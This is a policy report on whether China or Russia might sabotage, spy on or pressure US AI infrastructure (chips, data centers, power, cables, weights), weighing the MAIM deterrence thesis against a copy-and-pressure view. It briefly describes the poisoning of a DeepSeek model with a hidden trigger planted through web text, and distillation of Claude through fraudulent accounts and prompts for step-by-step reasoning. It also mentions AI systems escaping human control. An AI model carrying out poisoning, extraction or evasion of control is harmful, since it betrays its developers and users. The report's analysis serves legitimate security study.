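# Chinese and Russian retaliation against US AI infrastructure

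## What AI infrastructure is and what retaliation could mean

AI infrastructure is the chips, data centers, power supplies, network links and models that companies need to train and run artificial intelligence. Most of the world's computing capacity for AI is in the United States, and a few American companies own most of it. That makes it valuable to the US economy and military, and a possible target for China and Russia. Retaliation would mean either country harming this infrastructure in response to an American act, such as a ban on chip exports, a cyberattack or a decision to fight for Taiwan.

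### From the chip factory to the user

The model behind a US chatbot runs on chips that were almost certainly made in Taiwan. Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but have other companies make them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a single firm, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes almost every leading AI chip. DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at over 90 percent.

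Some of this work is slowly moving to Arizona. TSMC raised its planned investment there to $265 billion on its July *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), but its chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave no firm schedule. The company is also building 13 plants in Taiwan. In January, before TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona, the Taiwanese economist Lien Hsien-ming predicted that less than 15 percent of its most advanced production would be in the United States by 2029, according to bne IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected* (2026).

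How long a replacement takes depends on what is lost. A company that loses some of its chips can order more. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from the research institute Epoch AI, allows about half a year for orders of up to a billion dollars, assuming the factories are running. If a factory itself is lost, a new one takes two to three years to build and another one to two to bring up to speed, according to Wei, as quoted by the industry site SemiWiki. There is little spare capacity in the meantime. Wei told analysts in July that even packaging, the step that joins finished pieces of silicon into a working unit, was so tight that it limited his customers' growth.

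The chips go into a data center, a warehouse-like building full of servers in racks. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, note that a rack of AI chips can draw over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors. The power turns into heat, and some large sites use up to five million gallons of water a day to remove it.

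The United States hosts 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, by Stanford HAI's count, which includes ordinary data centers as well as those used for AI. The location of AI chips is a better guide to where AI infrastructure is. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's new compute, meaning processing capacity for training and running AI models, has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's total compute at the end of 2025.

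*How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that builders can put up the shell of a data center in 18 to 24 months in most of the country. The largest sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to Epoch AI data in GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Getting electricity to the building often takes longer than building it, and Lovely gives a national average of four years for getting power.

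Part of that delay comes from the equipment between the power plant and the servers. Transformers raise voltage so that electricity can travel long distances and lower it again for use, and switchgear connects and cuts off circuits. Both sit at or near the American sites they serve. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* reports a mid-2025 survey in which US buyers faced an average wait of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for one that links a generator to the grid. Switchgear took 44 weeks. Worldwide, the International Energy Agency (IEA) found waits of up to four years for large transformers. In S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026), the head of Hitachi Energy, the biggest manufacturer, put the wait at up to 40 months.

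Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told Power Magazine that the industry had exaggerated the shortage to drive up prices, and that he could deliver a standard substation unit 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the drawings. He has a commercial interest in promising fast delivery. These wait times are for ordinary customers ordering during a boom. After an attack, recovery could be faster if a government released a spare or moved the damaged site to the front of the queue, or much slower if many sites needed the same part in the same month.

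The site also needs a connection to its users. The question from Ohio may travel entirely overland, but submarine cables carry over 99 percent of intercontinental data, according to *International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience* (2026), a report from ITU, the UN agency for digital technology. These cables let an American data center serve users in Europe or Asia with little loss of speed, because a model takes far longer to work out an answer than the data takes to cross the globe, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains.

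Broken cables are the quickest of the large physical parts to restore, though repairs can take days, weeks or months (UN News, 2026). The steps listed in the ITU report (finding the fault, readying a ship, sailing, lifting the cable, splicing it, reburying it and testing it) take one to three weeks in total under ordinary conditions. But ships and permits are not always ready, and the average wait before a repair started rose from under 20 days in 2012 to over 50 in 2024. ITU's *Submarine cable resilience* estimates that laying a new cable can take over two years.

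This hardware is only useful with a model, which developers make in a training run. During a run, a large cluster of chips processes text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the model as it goes. Stanford HAI records runs of over 100 days, and a cluster can contain more than 100,000 chips. Training produces the weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. The largest models whose size is public have about a trillion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

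A model's weights are not tied to one site as a factory is. A developer can keep copies in several buildings and restore a lost one in hours or days, and it would have to repeat the training only if every copy were lost. Developers also save the partly trained model at intervals, so an interrupted training run need not start over. Because the weights are so easy to copy, they are also about the easiest part of the AI supply chain to steal, even though they are its most expensive product.

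Inference, the last step, is running the finished model to answer the question from Ohio. Companies can spread this work over many sites, and if one fails, the others can take its users as long as they have spare chips. Spare chips may be scarce, because demand for AI compute already exceeds supply, according to *Securing the Stack* (2026) from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank.

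An attacker could stop an AI company's servers without touching anything the company owns, for example by causing a power failure at a town utility. *The Invisible Backbone*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts models, computing facilities, chipmaking and delivery platforms as the AI sector proper. It treats electricity, water and communications as outside systems on which the sector depends, except where they were built specifically for AI.

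### Kinds of hostile act

A state could hurt American AI or profit from it in several ways, only some of which involve breaking anything. The examples here are invented.

Espionage is secretly taking information without damaging the system it comes from. For example, an intruder could copy an AI laboratory's model weights without affecting its chatbot.

Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping access to a network so as to be able to disrupt it later. It often starts with the same kind of break-in as espionage. For example, a foreign military unit might obtain a working login at a power company, take nothing, and check twice a year that the login still works. Even if the company's engineers notice, they may have no way to tell this from espionage, because the difference lies in what the intruder plans to do.

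Sabotage means deliberately damaging or disrupting a system, openly or covertly. For example, a foreign agent might pay a local man to set fire to a warehouse of electrical transformers.

A state applies economic pressure through trade, investment or regulation, mostly openly and under its own laws. For example, a ministry could stop licensing exports of a metal that chipmakers need and signal that licenses will resume when Washington drops a tariff. A production line may then stop even though nothing has been damaged.

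An influence campaign tries to change what people believe or how they decide, usually while hiding who is behind it. For example, two hundred fake residents of a rural county might complain online about the water a planned data center would use, and the county board might then reject the project. Real residents may have the same complaint, so it would be very hard to tell how much the fake ones affected the decision.

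Many such acts belong to what analysts call the gray zone, meaning hostile conduct that is often deniable and not severe enough to provoke a military response.

### Retaliation and prevention

Retaliation is a response to something another state has already done, while prevention aims to stop something it might do later. If China cut off supplies of materials because the United States had banned a chip sale, that would be retaliation. If China disabled a data center because it feared the model being trained there, that would be prevention, even if the United States had done nothing to China.

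Preventive and retaliatory attacks would probably look different in practice. A preventive attack must hit the most advanced work before the feared model is finished, and it can succeed in complete secrecy, even if the victim blames an equipment failure. Retaliation can come at any time and hit anything that hurts, including targets unrelated to AI, but the other government must at least suspect who did it and why, or it will learn nothing from it. The United States could avoid retaliation by not doing what would provoke it. Avoiding a preventive attack seems much harder, because it would require persuading a rival that the American project was not a mortal danger.

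Many published scenarios don't distinguish retaliation from prevention. One reason is that they start from what an attacker could break, and a broken transformer is the same whatever the motive. The Modern War Institute article, for example, lists imposing costs, signaling resolve and disrupting military operations as reasons to strike a data center. Imposing costs fits retaliation, while disrupting military operations is closer to prevention. Deterrence also blurs the distinction, because a government threatens retaliation to prevent the action it would retaliate against.

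A government that acts out of fear may also prefer to say that it was provoked, because international law permits some measures short of force in response to another state's wrongful act but leaves little room for attacks on a distant threat. Motives can be mixed. Vogt and Kollars describe Iran's March 2026 strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf as retaliation, but Iranian state media, according to the American Security Project, said the aim was to find out whether the sites hosted US military and intelligence work.

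### Three grades of evidence

Attribution means establishing who carried out an act and on whose orders. It is often the weakest part of an account of covert action. Claims about such action fall into three grades.

An act is attributed when a government, a court or a competent investigator has publicly named the party responsible and given evidence or a stated level of confidence. For example, in February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported with high confidence that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had kept access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks. The Chinese government denies this. This kind of attribution falls short of proof in court because agencies rarely publish all they know, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust them.

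An act is suspected when the damage or intrusion is real and the circumstances point to a state, but public evidence does not establish who did it or whether it was deliberate. Several cable breaks in the Baltic Sea and around Taiwan are suspected acts. An act is hypothetical when it exists only in a scenario, a war game or a laboratory test. A Chinese missile strike on a data center in the American interior is one example. Calling an act hypothetical means there is no case to study, and is not a judgment of how likely it is.

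Each grade applies to a single claim, and one event can involve several claims. Investigators may establish which ship's anchor cut a cable but only suspect that a government ordered it. Volt Typhoon's access is better documented than the plan for using it.

### The two main views

On one view, China or Russia would sabotage American AI projects if it believed the United States was about to gain a decisive lead. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, the thesis that rival states will deter each other by threatening such sabotage.

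On the other view, China and Russia have more to gain in peacetime from spying on American AI companies, copying their models and applying economic pressure than from damaging infrastructure. They would turn to destruction only in a war or on the brink of one, when data centers would be among many targets.

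## The case that rivals would sabotage American AI to stop a lead

MAIM comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares data for training models. The paper discusses superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and what rival states would do if one country seemed about to get it alone.

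### How the argument runs

The argument is that rivals would fear for their survival. A state that alone had superintelligence could design weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and might even learn to disable their nuclear forces. It could promise not to, but nobody could enforce the promise afterwards. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that such a promise from the United States would reassure Russia, for one. Rivals would also be in danger if the leading state lost control of its own system, so they have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or to go wrong.

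American models are only months ahead of Chinese ones, which seems too small a lead to threaten a rival's survival, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the gap could widen suddenly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. A country that started one a few months early might finish far ahead.

On this view, AI projects are also easier to damage than to defend. The most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories remarkably lax, and think a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money, so a company that did it would fall behind its competitors.

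If all this is right, a losing state has both the motive and the means to sabotage its rival. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects" rather than wait for a rival to use superintelligence against them. Their TIME op-ed, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, predicts this of both Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, and adds that Putin has little chance of getting the technology first. Russia may therefore have the stronger motive, since China can still hope to compete in AI and Russia can't, as Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

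Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is partly a prediction that states will sabotage a rival's AI projects to stop it from taking the lead, and partly a recommendation that states leave their own projects open to attack to deter a race. Only the prediction bears on whether anyone will attack American data centers, and it could be correct even if the recommendation is bad advice.

### The steps of escalation

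Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to start covertly and become more open. A state begins with espionage to learn what its rival is building. It may then use insiders or hackers to secretly spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that doesn't work, it can openly launch cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply. Physical attacks on data centers are the last resort before wider hostilities that extend beyond AI.

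Each step is supposed to warn the victim that worse will follow. The warning is weakest at the covert stage, because a saboteur who wants the victim to understand the warning has to give up some of the secrecy that made the step safe.

The ladder implies that if American companies made their AI projects very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes that situation as dangerously unstable, and Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), researchers at RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government, propose nearly the opposite in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They would deter conflict by making American AI resilient.

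Every step on this ladder is preventive, not retaliatory. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a state disrupts a project because it sees an imminent threat, "not in response to an attack". MAIM is therefore little help in predicting how China would respond to a chip ban or a tariff. Retaliation would follow only if Washington identified the attacker and struck back.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks

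The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. But MAIM threatens a first strike against a country that has attacked nobody, while MAD threatens a second strike. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, and say a closer parallel is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks the difference is fatal to MAIM. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAD kept the peace because a first strike was futile, and that MAIM makes first strikes a standing policy.

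*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) works out part of the difference mathematically. Take a state considering a nuclear first strike. Let π be the chance that the strike wipes out the enemy's arsenal, D the damage the state suffers if it doesn't, and I the cost of launching. Striking pays only if victory is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If a strike has a 90 percent chance of disarming the enemy, victory must be worth about 12 to justify the attack, but if the chance is 10 percent, victory must be worth 910. An arsenal that can survive an attack therefore makes starting a war much harder to justify. A more destructive war is harder still to justify, which makes everyone safer.

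In a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, this protection disappears. In the model, the loser has no way to strike back, and holding off doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely. D drops out of the formula, so even the prospect of a terrible disaster doesn't make a state less willing to deploy the technology first. MAIM can be read as an attempt to restore a penalty by making the leading country expect an attack before it finishes.

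The threat of sabotage may not deter as well as the threat of nuclear retaliation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, listed the conditions that had made MAD reliable. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who sent it, and enough of the victim's own missiles will survive and get through. Nuclear weapons also don't launch themselves, and both sides understand how nuclear deterrence works. Wildeford and Delaney found that AI did not clearly meet any of these conditions.

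Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. They argue that a scheme that doesn't rest on retaliation doesn't need missiles that can survive an attack. It doesn't need attribution either, because a developer who fears sabotage will be cautious whoever the saboteur might be. Their reply addresses much of the list, but not whether a rival could tell when to strike or would dare to.

### Gladstone AI's evidence on cheap attacks

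MAIM also depends on sabotage being practical. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the most specific published claims about this. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who wrote it, run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on the security implications of AI. Over 12 months they interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces and intelligence officers, AI researchers, and executives of companies that design and build data centers. In November 2024 they also toured a data center with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals, who looked for ways to attack it.

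The brothers concluded that an attacker with $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data center for more than six months. Their main figures came from two people. A special forces operator estimated that an attack on a key component would cost under $20,000 if the attacker already had the necessary parts. When asked how long repairs would take, the site's security lead answered, "A year? Six months at least."

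Both people probably knew the subject, but they gave their estimates in conversation, and nobody tested the attack or the repair. Harris and Harris blacked out the method and the component, for good reason, so outside engineers can't check either number. But they also report that, according to one operator, simple and cheap additions to the site would block the least expensive versions of the attack. They say special government powers could considerably shorten the wait for key parts. And one $2 billion site is a small share of an industry that is spending hundreds of billions.

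The brothers say they heard of two attacks on AI data centers, according to Perrigo's TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a top American company's data center. In the other, attackers targeted a component whose loss would have shut down a similar site for months, but they failed. The second would be a rare example of attempted sabotage against American AI. But the account gives no company, date or culprit, so it doesn't show that a state was involved.

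The report is much surer about espionage. It says all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). OpenAI told TIME that the claims about its security appeared outdated. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, agreed that Chinese attackers had the advantage over American AI companies, though his example was of criminals stealing from Nvidia.

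Harris and Harris describe a scenario that their national security sources consider very possible. When a US laboratory gets close to superintelligence, China notices, steals what it needs to build its own, quietly sabotages the American work, and has Chinese companies finish building its version. Some of these sources, including former National Security Agency officers, thought theft combined with sabotage was the most likely outcome if nothing changed.

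These are informed opinions, but interviews of this kind are better evidence of what an attacker could do than of what a government has decided to do. People who spent their careers breaking into places will find ways to break in, but they have no special insight into what Xi Jinping would risk. The report isn't fully independent support for MAIM either, since it credits private correspondence with Hendrycks for the idea that mutual sabotage could settle into an equilibrium. It also claims that China could do harm in a separate way, by exploiting or withholding the components it makes for American data centers.

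### The America First Policy Institute's version

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming superintelligence. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, reasons that a country can catch up in a technology race by innovating faster or by slowing its competitor down. China has been doing the first through theft and distillation, which means training its models on the answers of American ones, and it would be natural for it to try the second as well.

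This gives China a more ordinary motive than MAIM does. A government that wants to catch up could find sabotage useful at any time, as long as it took few resources and was hard to trace, while one that fears for its survival might attack once, near the end of the race.

Mahmood's evidence is stronger for theft than for sabotage. A criminal conviction and the companies' own reports support the claim of theft, but Mahmood says only that China "may soon" commit sabotage. One supposed early sign is that China made researchers at the AI company DeepSeek hand in their passports, which keeps talent at home but damages nothing in America. The main technical example is a Western researcher who planted a hidden trigger in a DeepSeek model by putting text on the open internet. This shows that outsiders can tamper with a model, but it is a case of a Westerner tampering with a Chinese model. Mahmood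 also says China might eventually try to delete saved training progress, put bugs into training code and take data centers offline. Despite its title, the brief contains no attributed case of Chinese sabotage against American AI.

### Objections and replies

Mazarr doubts that the decisive moment will arrive. He expects superintelligence to come in "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields, with years between a discovery and a resulting weapon or product. China would then have no reason to strike on any particular day. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see no moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching, and care as much about using AI as about having the best model.

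Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that states can't stake their security on those companies being wrong. That is a fair point about how a cautious government ought to think. But Mazarr's point is about how Chinese experts seem to think, which is better evidence of whether China would attack, at least until their view changes.

Wildeford and Delaney offer another reason for doubt. If China can steal the weights of the best American model, it may never fall far enough behind to feel desperate. A commenter defending MAIM replied under their article that stealing weights is arguably a maiming attack too, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. That may be right, but it makes MAIM very hard to test, because every theft would then count as evidence both for MAIM and for the opposing view that China would rather copy American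 AI than break it.

The credibility objection is that China might be too afraid of the United States to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data center would be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war, especially since the company could rebuild or move its training elsewhere after an attack. Most of the world also regards training a model as normal business and would be outraged by the bombing of a data center.

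Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer at the lower end of the escalation ladder. Military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on a rival's technology, since that is already their job. At the higher end, they expect attitudes to change once governments grasp what is at stake, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. There is some sign of this in the United States. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported on a proposal that Washington consider military strikes on Chinese data centers to keep China from reaching AGI. But a change in attitudes would not make American retaliation less frightening. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM doesn't need attribution, but an attacker would still have to worry about being found out. The objection seems strong against open strikes and much weaker against hacking that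 China could deny.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, warns that spies can count chips and data centers but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because it had needed much less hardware than comparable American models. Progress may also come faster than intelligence agencies can follow, and in many laboratories at once. Spying could itself raise tensions, because information about a rival's progress also helps the spying country catch up.

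A state can err by missing a real breakthrough and doing nothing, or by attacking a harmless project. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and assumes it is racing to build superintelligence, when China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. A frightened government might well strike on poor evidence, since it could regard waiting too long as the worse mistake.

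Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but they blame the race for superintelligence, not MAIM. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave states time to notice and respond. They also want states to discuss their red lines and develop ways to inspect each other's data centers. Those measures might help if governments adopted them, but without them the two sides do not disagree much. Hendrycks and Khoja, too, think that bad information could push states into attacking early, and that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. So Arnold's objection is a reason to doubt that MAIM would keep the peace, but not much of a reason to think American data centers are safe.

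Mazarr and two RAND colleagues object that a country that gives up its AI project under threat of sabotage loses about as much as one whose project is wrecked, so it may as well carry on and risk the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the project by forcing the country to spend money on protection and pushing it toward less alarming kinds of research. If the RAND objection is right and threats don't stop the leader, the rival will have to choose between carrying them out and backing down.

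Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that China attacks and the United States backs down. The first two estimates alone give a 42 percent chance of attacks on that scale. These are one analyst's guesses about a future in which superintelligence is within reach. Multiplying them also treats the steps as largely independent, although Delaney notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

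### Chinese and Russian views

No Chinese or Russian official is known to have endorsed MAIM. Nearly all the debate about it has been in English, much of it among Americans writing about what the Chinese government would do.

Chinese scholars who write about AI and security for foreign readers tend to recommend cooperation. In June 2026, a month after the Chinese and American presidents agreed to start government talks on AI, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published a collection of essays called *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In it, the center's deputy director, Xiao Qian, warns that governments may find it harder to tell a technical malfunction from a deliberate attack. That would be a serious problem if rivals were covertly sabotaging AI projects, because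 a failed training run might be either. Another contributor, Lu Chuanying, calls the technical route to AGI ambiguous and its timing unpredictable, which fits Mazarr's impression that Chinese experts don't see a decisive moment coming.

One motive for sabotage in the MAIM paper is the fear that superintelligence could be dangerous for everyone, and some Chinese scientists share that fear. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for putting safety first in an interview that state media published in February 2026 under the headline *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry*.

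None of this shows what Chinese military planners think, and there seems to be no comparable Russian writing on the thesis. A government planning to sabotage American AI in secret would have no reason to say so. But a threat can only deter someone who has heard it, and neither Beijing nor Moscow has publicly threatened such sabotage.

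## The case that rivals would copy and pressure in peacetime and destroy only in war

Chinese companies have worked hard to copy American AI, and there is no publicly known case of the Chinese government sabotaging it. On the second main view, this will stay true as long as the two countries are at peace. The view has no founding paper like *Superintelligence Strategy*. The arguments for it come from testimony to Congress, intelligence assessments and studies of Chinese hacking.

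### Why copying pays better than breaking

Copying an American model gives a Chinese company a better model of its own, while sabotaging an American data center only delays one company's work. That company's American competitors would probably benefit first, since they could take over its customers.

Sabotaging American AI might even slow down Chinese AI. In *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, his April testimony to a House committee, Mahmood (2026) argues that Chinese AI development relies largely on distilling American models. He points out that the best Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind, and thinks independent research would be very unlikely to produce such a steady lag. A steady shortage of chips might also produce one, and Mahmood concedes that it is hard to say how much distillation speeds China up. But if he is right, anything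 that held back American laboratories would soon hold back Chinese ones, which would make the sabotage he warns about less attractive to China.

China's AI industry also still wants American hardware. Andrew Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026) that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips. David Feith writes in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as China's best. He cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei may produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity this year as the United States. An open attack on American infrastructure would at least make American chips harder to get.

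Spies have their own reason to avoid damage, which sends the victim's engineers looking for an intruder and may end access that took years to get. Chinese hackers have been stealing American technology for over two decades, and Lohn sees AI as the latest thing worth stealing. He recalls hopes, around the time Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met in 2015, that China would stop hacking for commercial gain, but he hears less of that optimism now.

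Beijing does not want to depend on the United States, though. Lohn notes that China blocks American AI services and that American companies refuse to sell them there. Washington loosened its chip controls in late 2025, but in April 2026 the commerce secretary told the Senate that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips. Lohn thinks Chinese leaders may fear relying on technology that a foreign government could cut off in a crisis. If China becomes self-sufficient, it will have less to lose from damaging American AI.

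In peacetime, Beijing can respond to American measures in open and reversible ways, such as restricting mineral exports.

### Distillation and theft

The most detailed public account of distillation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes about four-fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 1 percent to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

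| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers and politically safe replies |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gave DeepSeek data for training its own model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

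Anthropic says it identified each laboratory with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, what other companies had seen. Outsiders can't check those records. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips and argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for them. But Mahmood writes that Google, OpenAI and xAI have made similar accusations, and that OpenAI has reported distillation from Russia as well. Feith adds that the White House said in April it had information about industrial-scale campaigns, mainly from China, that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

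The practice therefore seems well established, but Beijing's role in it is unclear. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to companies and did not say that the Chinese government had ordered them. Lohn reviewed the statutes on hacking, copyright and economic espionage and found that none of them clearly settles whether distillation breaks American law. Distillation also doesn't damage the model being copied, and Claude worked as well after 16 million exchanges as before.

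Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the best-documented theft from inside an American AI company. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He had taken thousands of pages of confidential material, some of it about how Google runs its AI data centers, and had founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models. Mahmood quotes a message Ding sent to a Chinese chat group about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

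Economic espionage is a more serious charge than theft of trade secrets because prosecutors must show that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Judge Vince Chhabria set aside the seven economic espionage counts against Ding, a former Google engineer, because the evidence did not establish this, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The seven trade-secret convictions stand. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

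Mahmood had told Congress in April that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers set off the thefts, and that Ding meant them to benefit China's national AI program. Since the ruling, the case has been good evidence that an insider stole AI secrets to build a Chinese business, but much weaker evidence that he was working for Beijing.

### The campaign against data centers

The influence operation that OpenAI described in June 2026 targeted the construction of AI infrastructure. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI thinks the users were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments.

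They wrote their prompts in Chinese and posed as Americans from various backgrounds. They asked for short comments and comic strips claiming that data centers were raising household electricity bills. Some of the material drew on a regional newspaper's reporting about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. Probably fake accounts on X then posted the results with links to real news stories.

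Hardly anyone seems to have noticed the campaign. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operators' own activity and did not think they had shifted public opinion. It published the case because the campaign showed Chinese operators trying out arguments against AI infrastructure. OpenAI wants data centers built and has an interest in discrediting people who oppose them, so it had reason to exaggerate the campaign's reach. That makes its modest account more believable.

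OpenAI also banned a second group of accounts, which had produced cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. It linked them to a network on X that falsely claimed someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data. Those posts, too, drew little or no response, and OpenAI could not establish which institution the account holders belonged to. The false claims may have been a small act of retaliation, since they came at about the time President Trump announced an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. They may also have been meant to hurt a competitor. They followed a Communist Party meeting that had made AI an industrial priority, and OpenAI compares them with earlier Chinese campaigns against Western rare earths companies, including one from 2022 against a planned plant in Texas.

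Industry groups have made much wider claims. According to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*, they believe that China and its proxies are driving a flood of automated posts against data centers, but admit they can't say how many. Their examples come from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland. One is "Indiana Life", a Facebook page with 44,000 followers that somebody runs from Bangladesh. Such a page might belong to a Chinese campaign, but its owner might equally be after advertising money. Some of the posts just repeated American news stories.

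Senator Tom Cotton (2026) asked the Justice Department to investigate on June 10, the day OpenAI's findings became news, alleging that China is behind a network of American nonprofits that campaign against AI infrastructure. He cites a report from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and does not rely on OpenAI's findings. He writes that foreign-funded charities tied to the campaign have reportedly given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups, a significant portion of it to groups that oppose data centers. He acknowledges that nobody has charged any organization in the network with acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

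These are still allegations, and foreign influence is hardly needed to explain American opposition to data centers. In a Gallup survey that Axios cites, 71 percent of Americans opposed building data centers in their own communities. A few comics that almost nobody shared can't have done much to create so large a majority. Elena Schlossberg, a campaigner in Northern Virginia, told Axios that she knew the opposition was real because she talked to people all over the country who wanted help.

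Chinese officials reject the general American view of China as a threat. After US intelligence agencies published their 2025 threat assessment, Liu Pengyu, spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington, said the United States had long "hyped up" the China threat as an excuse to keep its military hegemony, according to StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S*. He spoke before Anthropic and OpenAI published their findings, so he was not responding to them.

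### When Beijing would order destruction

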